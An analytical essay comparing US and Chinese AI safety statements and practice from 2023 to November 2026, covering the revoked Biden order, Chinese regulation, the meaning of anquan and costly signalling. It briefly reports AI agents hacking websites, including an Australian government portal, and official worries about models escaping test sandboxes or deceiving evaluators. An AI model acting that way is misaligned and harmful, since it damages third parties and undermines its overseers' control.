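# Words and practice on AI safety: the United States and China compared

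## The two governments' stated positions on AI safety

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told fellow leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of artificial intelligence (AI), according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Later that day, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should guard against the "safety risks" of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account of their talks by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

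These positions appear to be opposites, but a day later Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). China's leaders, meanwhile, worry acutely about falling further behind the United States and are pushing hard to catch up, according to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Judging either government by its statements requires knowing what the words mean, who said them and what legal force they carry.

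### Frontier AI and the risks both governments name

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 would be unremarkable in late 2026. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about biology and planning a trip. Developers do not program these abilities one by one, and they often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Much of AI safety policy therefore concerns who tests models, at what stage, and what happens after a bad result. Developers also build frontier models into agents, which carry out tasks online over many steps with little supervision.

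Officials in both countries worry about misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by hacking infrastructure or getting help building a biological weapon. They also worry about loss of control, where a system does something nobody asked for and its operators cannot readily stop it. In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a summit statement on frontier AI whose signatories expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and unintended problems of control.

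Chinese bodies have since become quite specific. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, lists three possibilities in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework: models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, described that list to The Indian Express in September 2026 and noted that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had cited uncontrollable agents and cyber threats from non-state groups as matters for the two countries to discuss. Trump himself was vaguer in Shenzhen, where he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management.

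The worry about control became practical in 2026. Daily Sabah reported that agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories then reported similar incidents. On 1 September China's internet regulator called for vigilance over frontier models that get around sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Anthropic, another American developer, listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

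### Who speaks and who can bind in Washington

Only Congress can pass a federal statute, which binds companies until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. By autumn 2026, Congress had passed no general statute on frontier AI safety, although members had introduced bills, including one co-sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban the development of superintelligence.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote, so a president can act fast, but it can bind private companies only through powers Congress has already given an agency, and the next president can cancel it. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 used an existing statute on defence production to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and signed his own order to reverse what the White House, in *President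 Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), called "harmful Biden Administration AI policies". Presidential memoranda work in much the same way. Under one of them, the June 2026 directive on AI in the national security agencies, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting its obligations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

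The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and a company that sells them without a required licence faces penalties. On 16 November 2026 the department moved to restrict China's access further, including access to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The department has much less power over AI models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power of its own to block a release. The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in 2025.

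US states can also pass laws that bind AI companies. Federal action that overrides or blocks such laws is called preemption. Congress can preempt a state law directly. A president acting alone has weaker tools, such as telling the Justice Department to sue or attaching conditions to federal money. Trump signed an order on preemption in December 2025. It was meant to protect AI companies from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime", which the White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), blamed on differing state laws.

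### Who speaks and who can bind in Beijing

In China, the Communist Party leadership sets the direction and state bodies turn it into rules. Every ministry must work toward a Party decision, though the decision is not itself a law. The most important decision on AI safety came in July 2024 from the Third Plenum, a meeting of top Party leaders that produces a five-year blueprint for policy. The decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation.

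Under the Party, state bodies make laws and rules of different rank. The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations. Ministries and regulators issue "measures", which rank below both but still bind companies. The main issuer of measures on AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's chief internet regulator. In 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China and allow regulators to inspect their training data and algorithms.

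A standard is a technical specification, and many Chinese standards are formally voluntary. They gain force when a regulator makes meeting them a condition of approval. A company must file a model with the CAC before legally launching it, and the model must pass the CAC's standards to be filed, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. A framework has even less force. TC260's Framework 3.0 is guidance, as Zhao stressed to The Indian Express, and so are the practice guides on AI agents that the committee has been preparing since the summer of 2026. The most alarming risks on China's list, such as a model that deceives its evaluators, therefore appear in a document that regulators cannot enforce on its own.

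The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but makes no rules for companies. In May 2026 its spokesperson announced that Xi and Trump had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Reuters asked in September about American calls to slow frontier development, another spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions rather than a regulator, as its contact for foreign AI safety institutes.

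In 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry wrote that people should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan classed that document as soft law from one ministry. Xi took up the idea in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. He repeated it in the summer of 2026, at the White House on 24 September, as reported in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), and again in Shenzhen. His use of the idea is some evidence that the leadership cares about it, but all five statements are declarations of principle that do not oblige developers to do anything.

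Binding rules are also harder to make in the United States than in China. An American agency needs authority from Congress and must expect companies to challenge it in court. The CAC also cites statutes as the basis for its measures, but no independent court is likely to strike them down. The number of binding rules in each country therefore reflects how easy they are to make as well as how concerned the government is about safety.

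### What anquan means

Official translators render the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) as "safety", but it also means "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for harm a system causes by accident or through its own behaviour, and "security" for protection against an enemy. *Anquan* covers both, and in official Chinese usage it extends to political security, the protection of Party rule. A Chinese text on "AI *anquan*" may concern a model that escapes its operators' control, hackers who break into a model, or a chatbot that discusses a banned subject. Some analysts write "safety/security" when the context doesn't show which meaning is intended.

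Xi's remark in Shenzhen is probably an example. The official English version uses "safety risks". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which also draws on Xinhua, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which relies on the Chinese foreign ministry, both use "security risks". All three presumably translate the same Chinese words. English readers will take "safety risks" to mean AI escaping human control, but they might as easily take "security risks" to mean threats to national defence.

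Colville argues that Western observers overestimate how much agreement such language shows. His main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025, which require developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability", come first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. In sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write, advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power. Colville also asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and instead praised the government's preservation work.

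That is good evidence about what *anquan* means in those standards, but it does not settle what the word means elsewhere. Sheehan found that the Third Plenum's clause on AI appears alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while the control of AI-generated content has a separate section. "Safety" therefore looks like a fair translation in that clause, though Sheehan found the official commentary on it mixed. One explainer dealt with jobs, privacy and international relations, whereas an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology".

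Because *anquan* is so broad, people who want faster AI development can use the word too. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. By that reasoning, lagging behind the United States is itself an *anquan* problem. The only reliable way to tell what the word means in a given case is to look at the dangers listed with it.

### "Super intelligence"

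The American vocabulary has changed as well. Trump was already objecting to the word "artificial" in July 2025, when he called AI "genius, pure genius", according to Firstpost's *'It's pure genius'* (2025). In September 2026 he ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits. The stated reason was that the new term better captures the technology's promise. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the change as part of an effort to shift the narrative about AI. The administration had reason to want such a shift, since 79% of Americans in a poll cited by Tom's Hardware considered AI safety more important than having frontier models.

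Officials have taken the order seriously. On 13 November 2026, a failure of unknown cause grounded all flights in the United States, and a reporter asked the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, whether it might be linked to AI. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember", he replied, then added that he could not rule anything out (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*).

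Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a system that outperforms humans at every cognitive task, which most of them regard as still to come, but the administration uses "SI" for AI of any kind. When Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", he meant AI in general, including systems that armies already have.

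It is unclear whether Beijing accepts the term. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Trump says Xi likes it. In the official Chinese account of the November meeting, Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence.

### Headline positions, 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Government | Stated position | Source |
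|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United States | Founds an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models | Sheehan |
| October 2023 | China | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative: AI must remain under human control | Sheehan |
| November 2023 | Both | Sign the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks | Sheehan |
| July 2024 | China | Party leadership calls for oversight systems for AI safety | Sheehan |
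| January 2025 | United States | Trump orders a reversal of Biden's AI policies and seeks "global AI dominance" | The White House |
| July 2025 | United States | AI Action Plan: faster innovation, more infrastructure, leadership abroad | The White House |
| July 2025 | China | Global AI Governance Action Plan: promises safe development worldwide | China Media Project |
| December 2025 | United States | Trump signs an order against differing state AI laws | The White House |
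| May 2026 | Both | Agree to hold a government dialogue on AI | Xinhua |
| June 2026 | United States | Directive on military and intelligence AI: commanders remain accountable | The White House |
| July 2026 | China | Xi calls for shared governance rules and technical standards | EconoTimes |
| 24 September 2026 | China | Xi urges AI safeguards at the White House | The Business Times |
| 24 September 2026 | United States | Trump resists curbs on AI | The Business Times |
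| 26 September 2026 | Both | Announce a channel for handling AI incidents | CBS News |
| 19 November 2026 | United States | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" of AI in any form | Daily Sabah |
| 19 November 2026 | China | Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for human control | Xinhua |
| 20 November 2026 | United States | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with China, without details | KJZZ |

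## What a gap between words and practice is, and what it shows

A rhetoric-practice gap is the difference between what a government says it will do or values on AI safety and what it does. Such gaps can arise in at least four ways:

- A government breaks a promise when it fails to act while the promise still stands. An example would be a government that pledged to test every frontier model before release and then let a company release one untested.
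- A government withdraws a promise when it openly cancels it, as Trump did in January 2025 by revoking Biden's order on AI.
- A government may not yet have reached an aim, as with the oversight systems for AI safety that China's Third Plenum called for in July 2024.
- A government may give different messages to different audiences, as when Xi talks to foreign leaders about human control while his regulators hand companies a list of risks that begins with violations of "core socialist values".

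Only a broken promise is clearly a breach of faith. A withdrawal is at least visible, although anyone who relied on the promise is still harmed. Other governments also learn something about how long the state's promises last, even if an earlier leader made the promise. An unreached aim eventually becomes a broken promise, but it is hard to say when unless the government set a date. The Third Plenum's blueprint covers five years, so 2029 is a fair time to judge it. Different messages may be compatible, since a government can care about both runaway models and political speech.

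A government can break a promise only if the promise rules something out. The statement "AI should remain under human control" rules out very little that a government would want to do. A pledge to test specific models by a set date is much easier to break, so a government that makes specific promises is more likely to be caught breaking one than a government that speaks in generalities.

### Consistency, adequacy and sincerity

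Consistency is whether a government's practice matches its words. Adequacy is how far its measures reduce the risk, whatever it promised. Sincerity is whether it holds the goals it states. A government can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

A state can be more consistent than another but provide less adequate protection. In an invented example, State A promises 8 units of protection against AI risks and delivers 4, while State B promises 2 and delivers 2. If the gap is the protection promised minus the protection delivered, A has a gap of 4 and B has none. But A's citizens have twice as much protection as B's. If the danger required 10 units, A would fall short by 6 and B by 8.

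Suppose A lowers its promise from 8 to 2 and cuts its protection from 4 to 2. Its gap falls to zero, but its citizens lose half their protection.

A gap between words and practice can have several causes, so these figures don't show whether State A was sincere. It may have delivered only 4 of the 8 units because it was insincere, meaning that it stated a goal it did not hold. It may also have had too few inspectors, a legislature that blocked the rest, or a new leader with other priorities. Or it may have wanted all 8 units but given up half of them when they got in the way of competition.

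Real protection does not come in units, and a testing programme and a labelling rule have no common scale. The example still matters when analysts use the United States after 2025 as a baseline for judging China's record. The federal government withdrew safety commitments that year, and Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership", as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. A government that promises less has fewer promises to break, so this baseline tends to make the United States look better on consistency and China look worse. It may do the opposite on adequacy, because China can more easily exceed a standard that the United States has lowered. Analysts who use the American record of 2023 and 2024, which contains more ambitious promises, may well reach different conclusions about both consistency and adequacy.

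### What a baseline can prove

Even strong evidence about China alone cannot support the claim that China is uniquely insincere, because similar evidence might exist about the United States. The comparison has to apply the same standard to both governments. If a Chinese declaration without an enforceable rule counts as a gap, so does an American one. If a change of president excuses an American reversal, a change in Party priorities should be considered as a possible excuse for a Chinese one.

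A comparison of two countries can also refute the claim that China is uniquely insincere more easily than it can establish it. The claim is false if the United States is just as insincere, but even if the United States is more sincere, other governments might be as insincere as China.

The reply that "the US does it too" is of limited use for the same reason. It counts against the claim that China is uniquely insincere, but not against the claim that it is insincere. A dispute over hacking is one example. Farrell (2013), in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, reproduced an essay he wrote with fellow international relations scholar Martha Finnemore after the leaks by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence analyst. American officials had been warning publicly about Chinese hacking, and Snowden confirmed that the United States was hacking Chinese military computers, Chinese phone companies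 and China's most prestigious university. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson then accused Washington of hypocrisy. The accusation was fair, but it did not justify China's own hacking.

### Hypocrisy without lying

Scholars of international relations have long treated such gaps as normal. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) used the term "organized hypocrisy" for situations in which actions do not follow norms. He was writing about sovereignty, where states endorse the principle that outsiders should not interfere in a country's affairs but have violated it throughout modern history.

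Krasner gave two main reasons for the gap between words and practice. States endorse norms that conflict, such as universal human rights and non-intervention, so they cannot honour all of them at once. And when a norm conflicts with a state's power or interests, the state usually follows its interests. He also argued that organized hypocrisy is typical of any political organisation whose leaders must appeal to different constituencies, and that it is worse in foreign affairs because foreign and domestic audiences often hold different norms. His argument applies readily to AI because both governments endorse safety and rapid development, and both speak to companies, citizens and foreign governments that want different things.

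On this account, one should expect a gap between words and practice in almost any state, so finding one in China is weak evidence of anything peculiar to China. The gap's size, how long it lasts and how the government responds when someone points it out are more informative.

Farrell and Finnemore went further and argued that American hypocrisy works so well because it "stems from sincerity". In their view, most American politicians do not notice how far their country's conduct departs from its ideals. They offered little direct evidence about what politicians believe, so this is a plausible account rather than a finding. But its plausibility is enough to show that failing to act on a statement does not prove the statement was insincere.

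One critic's reply to Farrell and Finnemore, in *More on US hypocrisy*, argued that Snowden's leaks had exposed no duplicity. The critic said that the two had no evidence that the United States ever denied such spying, and that the National Security Agency's own website described its collection of foreign intelligence. The objection seems too generous to Washington, which had been campaigning against Chinese hacking, but it is right that an accuser has to produce the statement that the conduct contradicts.

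A state can close the gap between its words and its practice by changing either one. Farrell and Finnemore thought the easiest way for Washington to do this would be to drop its high-minded rhetoric and admit to self-interest, as they said China and Russia did in 2013 by appealing to sovereignty. On AI, the United States and China have since nearly switched rhetoric. Xi talks about the common good of humanity, while Trump rejects "globalist regulation" and talks about winning.

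Early in Trump's first term, Farrell argued in *Trump's No Hypocrite* that hypocrisy requires some awareness of the difference between what one professes and what one does, which he thought Trump lacked. The essay was about foreign policy in general, so it does not settle whether the administration's AI statements are sincere. A state without hypocrisy is also not necessarily a better one. The following year, Farrell wrote in *Hypocrisy is a useful tool in foreign affairs* that a United States that abandoned all its ideals would make for a "cowardly and vicious" world. If a government still professes a safety goal, critics can at least hold it to that goal.

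### How costs can reveal sincerity

Costly signals may reveal what a government wants, even if its words and the gap between its words and practice do not. A statement is uninformative if a government could make it just as easily without meaning it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make their signals more informative. They can tie their hands, by arranging for domestic audiences to punish them later if they fail to follow through, or sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops.

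Another invented example shows why an action is better evidence of concern for safety when it requires a sacrifice. Suppose that any government gains 5 from being believed, and loses 7 if it builds a strict inspection regime for frontier models, because the regime slows development. A government with no interest in safety would end up 2 worse off, so it would not build the regime. A government that values the added safety at 4 would gain 9 and lose 7, so it would build it. An observer who sees the regime can therefore infer that the government cares about safety. If the loss were only 3, both governments would build the regime and the observer would learn nothing.

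In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied this reasoning to AI. It described four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it backs down | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset | Licensing and registration of algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
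| Installment costs | In the future | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools to account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the outset, with a chance to offset them later | More interpretable models, work on standards, alternative designs |

A costly measure is good evidence of concern about safety only if the government would probably not have taken it for some other reason. China's requirement that companies file their models with the Cyberspace Administration looks like a sunk cost under these categories, but companies bear much of the expense, and the regulator gets control over political content, which the Party wants anyway. American controls on chip exports reduce American firms' sales, but they also hold back a rival. Both governments had a reason to act that has nothing to do with models escaping control.

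The clearest costly signal would be a government that delayed or blocked a leading domestic model because of a bad safety test. It would be giving up some of the speed that both governments prize, and it would be hard to explain as censorship or as an attack on a competitor. Other good candidates are:

- a well-funded testing body with the power to stop a release;
- publication of bad results about a national champion;
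- access for independent testers whom the government does not control;
- outside verification of how the country's own data centres use their chips.

A speech or declaration counts for less, but it still counts for something if somebody can punish the leader for going back on it. Neither country meets that condition well. An American president answers to voters and Congress, but he faces little punishment for revoking a predecessor's promise. Chinese leaders face no competitive national election. Abandoning the principle of human control would probably embarrass Xi, but the principle is so vague that he is unlikely ever to need to abandon it.

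The absence of a costly signal is weaker evidence than its presence. A government may sincerely want safer models and still refuse to slow its own developers because it expects its rival to take advantage. Observers also disagree about the signals they see. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved a state appeared. But how credible the legislators found the signals varied with their foreign-policy dispositions rather than their military or political experience. The experiment was about resolve rather than safety, but if the result carries over, an American hawk and an American dove could judge Beijing's sincerity differently after seeing the same Chinese safety rule.

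### What the policy texts show

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a semantic network, a map of which terms occur near each other, to examine what governments mean by "safety." They analyzed official policy documents from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025, including laws, executive orders and strategic frameworks.

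They moved a window of 15 terms along the texts and counted how often two terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the two terms occur together more often than they would by chance. Guo and Zhang also measured how many other terms each term was linked to, and how well connected those terms were.

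In the American texts, the words closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the European texts, the closest was "health" (0.517). In the Chinese texts, the words closest to *anquan* were "stability" (0.242), "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights/interests" (0.225). The terms with the most influential connections in the American network were fields of use such as education, employment and finance, while those in the Chinese network concerned generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things: a product to certify in Europe, a system to make reliable in the United States, and a service that must not disturb social order in China.

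If they are right, some of the apparent gap between China's words and practice comes from translating *anquan* as "safety", and Beijing may have done roughly what it said in Chinese.

The American half of the finding is weakly supported, however. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts, while *anquan* occurs 196 times in the Chinese ones. A term that occurs once will normally fall inside 15 successive windows, and Guo and Zhang give a count of 15 for both "robustness" and "reliability". Each word therefore probably occurs just once in the whole American corpus, which is very little evidence of how Washington understands safety. The Chinese result is somewhat better supported, since the count for "stability" implies at least nine occurrences.

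The study has other limits. Guo and Zhang do not list all their documents, and the only American text they name as part of the corpus is Biden's revoked order. They also acknowledge that policy texts record an ideal that officials may not enforce. Their method only compares texts with each other, so it can help define a gap between words and practice but cannot measure one.

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 documents in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. They then graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its domestic audience. This makes their work useful here, since a concern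 raised only in diplomatic speeches would not appear in their results.

They found at least moderate overlap between the two countries on every major risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on poor reliability and on the lack of transparency for users. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, a category that includes help with biological weapons and systems that evade human control. American documents discussed systems that evade human control far more than Chinese ones did. The countries agreed less about what to do. Both favoured testing, but for different things. One Chinese state-linked institute put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, whereas the testing in Biden's order concerned how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

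These results fit badly with the idea that the two governments regulate wholly different things. They suggest that the governments share a set of worries but prioritize them differently and use different tools to address them. The approach of Siddiqui and colleagues is also more helpful for finding gaps, because an analyst can take a specific risk that a government names and look for a measure that addresses it.

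Their evidence is dated, though. They collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, with Biden's order prominent among them. The overlap they found is therefore largely between China and an American policy that has since been withdrawn. Sixteen of the documents came from companies, which do not speak for either government. The researchers settled disagreements through discussion and did not calculate how often they would have given a passage the same grade.

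### Unequal evidence

Much American policymaking happens in public. Members of Congress question officials and executives in open hearings, companies sue, agencies publish drafts, and people who lose an argument inside the government talk to reporters. The Chinese government deliberates mostly in private, so outsiders rely on finished documents and the changes between drafts.

Siddiqui and colleagues found a good example in a 2024 Chinese safety standard for generative AI, from the standards committee TC260. The standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped this. Officials may have decided that the risk was remote, that it belonged in another document, or that companies could not test for it, or somebody may have objected to the cost. The deletion therefore doesn't show whether the government was sincere. A similar deletion in Washington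 might well have led to a letter from a senator or an article quoting unnamed officials.

The same imbalance appears in collections of statements. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, gathered public remarks on the most serious dangers. Their American material includes Senate testimony and proposals by named senators, while their Chinese material relies heavily on scholars, a technical standard and an official diplomatic initiative. They found concern about loss of control in both countries, but noted that public statements give no insight into private discussions among policymakers. A Chinese professor's warning shows that people in China can voice the worry, but it doesn't show that the leadership shares it.

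This imbalance can distort a comparison in either direction. American contradictions are easier to document, so a simple count of them will make the United States look worse. But observers may also treat an unexplained Chinese decision as proof of bad faith when they would look for a bureaucratic reason for an American one. American openness also has limits, since it took a leak to confirm much of what Farrell and Finnemore described.

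The best remedy is to give most weight to evidence that is available for both countries: rules in force, the powers and budgets of testing bodies, penalties, and decisions to release or delay a model. Even then, the absence of a reported penalty means less in China than in the United States, because Chinese regulators can pressure a company without making it public.

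## United States: safety commitments withdrawn in 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was the most detailed statement on AI safety that the federal government had made, and it included a binding rule specifically for developers of frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), states that AI "must be safe and secure" and that this requires ways to test systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use".

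### What Biden's order required

The binding rule applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks. Two were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and enabling powerful cyber attacks. The third was evading human control through deception, so a binding American rule covered loss of control as early as 2023.

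The Commerce Department had 90 days to make companies developing these models report on:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they secured them;
- who held the models' weights (the trained parameters), and how they protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Until the government wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers. These included whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or copy itself.

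Biden also set interim thresholds. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, and the biological one in about 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic for the general threshold.

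Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about a fifth of that threshold, so the rule would mainly apply to the next generation of models.

The order did not require companies to run any of these tests, to pass them, or to wait for an official reply before releasing a model. A company that found its model could help someone build a biological weapon had to tell the government, but the order did not stop it from releasing the model. Most of the order's other instructions went to federal agencies, so AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector. This fits most of the text but understates the reporting rule.

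### How large the gap already was

Testing itself remained voluntary. In July 2023, seven leading companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Congress had given the institute only about $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for advanced models in September 2023, and other members of Congress introduced a bill to give the institute a basis in statute. Neither became law, so nearly all federal safety commitments rested on presidential authority.

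Biden's agencies carried out much of what he ordered. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the institute, published guidance on generative AI in July 2024, on the order's 270-day deadline. By the end of January 2024, the White House said the department had begun requiring developers to submit safety reports. But the department did not propose a permanent rule for regular reporting until September 2024, and had not completed it when Biden left office. It also never completed a rule it proposed in January 2024 to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

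Competition was already part of the policy under Biden. He wrote in the order that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead", and he wanted safeguards that would not "unduly" reduce the technology's benefits. Ben Buchanan, his White House adviser on AI, told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that continued American leadership in AI was fundamental to national security, and defended the administration's safety work in the same interview. Officials evidently weighed the risks of AI against the risk of losing the lead to China. That doesn't show that they put safety second, because the administration had no general power to hold back a dangerous model and so never had to decide whether to block one at the risk of losing that lead.

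The gap between words and practice was therefore substantial before Trump took office. Biden promised to reduce risks before companies deployed their systems, but he mostly got companies to provide information about those risks. This was more an unmet aim than a broken promise, since agencies met many of their deadlines and only Congress could pass the largest missing piece, a statute. It is still reasonable to fault Biden for the slow reporting rule, which his own department controlled.

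### The revocation and its stated reason

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. He did so in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a list of 78 items that he later sent to Congress. The AI order is 59th, between an item on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The introduction attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gives no reason specific to AI.

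Repealing the order withdrew a promise, but it also fulfilled one that the 2024 Republican platform had made to Trump's voters. The reporting rule immediately lost its basis, but there was still a legal basis for rules on cloud companies, although the instruction to write them was gone. Biden had based the proposed cloud rules on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, and Trump noted in his March letter to Congress that this emergency remained in effect.

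Trump stated his reason three days after the revocation, in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears in the text only where it cites the title of Biden's order, and the only danger from AI systems it mentions is ideological bias.

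Trump then told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. He had declared the policies barriers before his officials had checked which of them obstructed anything. His reason may still be true, but the order includes no evidence for it, such as a delayed model or an estimate of the cost of reporting.

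Some safeguards remained after the review. Trump ordered the White House budget office to revise two Biden memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI, and the office issued replacements in early April. Agencies were told to adopt AI faster, but they still had to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects and keep humans overseeing them. The federal government therefore kept a binding safety rule for its own use of AI while it dropped the one for frontier developers.

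### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to foreign governments on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he opened by saying he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and later said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

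Vance's most serious argument was that those demanding safety regulation are very often companies that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether a rule protects the public or the incumbent. That is a sensible question to ask of a licensing scheme, since a small company may be unable to afford a licence, but it is a weak objection to the rule Trump had just revoked. That rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations placed the burden on developers able to pay for enormous training runs and spared nearly all of the start-ups and graduate students Vance said he wanted to protect.

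Vance also undercut the claim that Biden had put up serious barriers. He said the United States led in AI because it had preserved "an open regulatory environment", yet Biden's order had been in force until three weeks earlier. Vance may have been thinking of a longer period, or of burdens still to come, but if American regulation had been open enough to produce that lead, Biden's order cannot have done much damage.

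Near the end of his speech, Vance said that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He did not deny the risks, and had just compared AI to a sabre, dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. But he was telling the summit that safety should come second to another goal.

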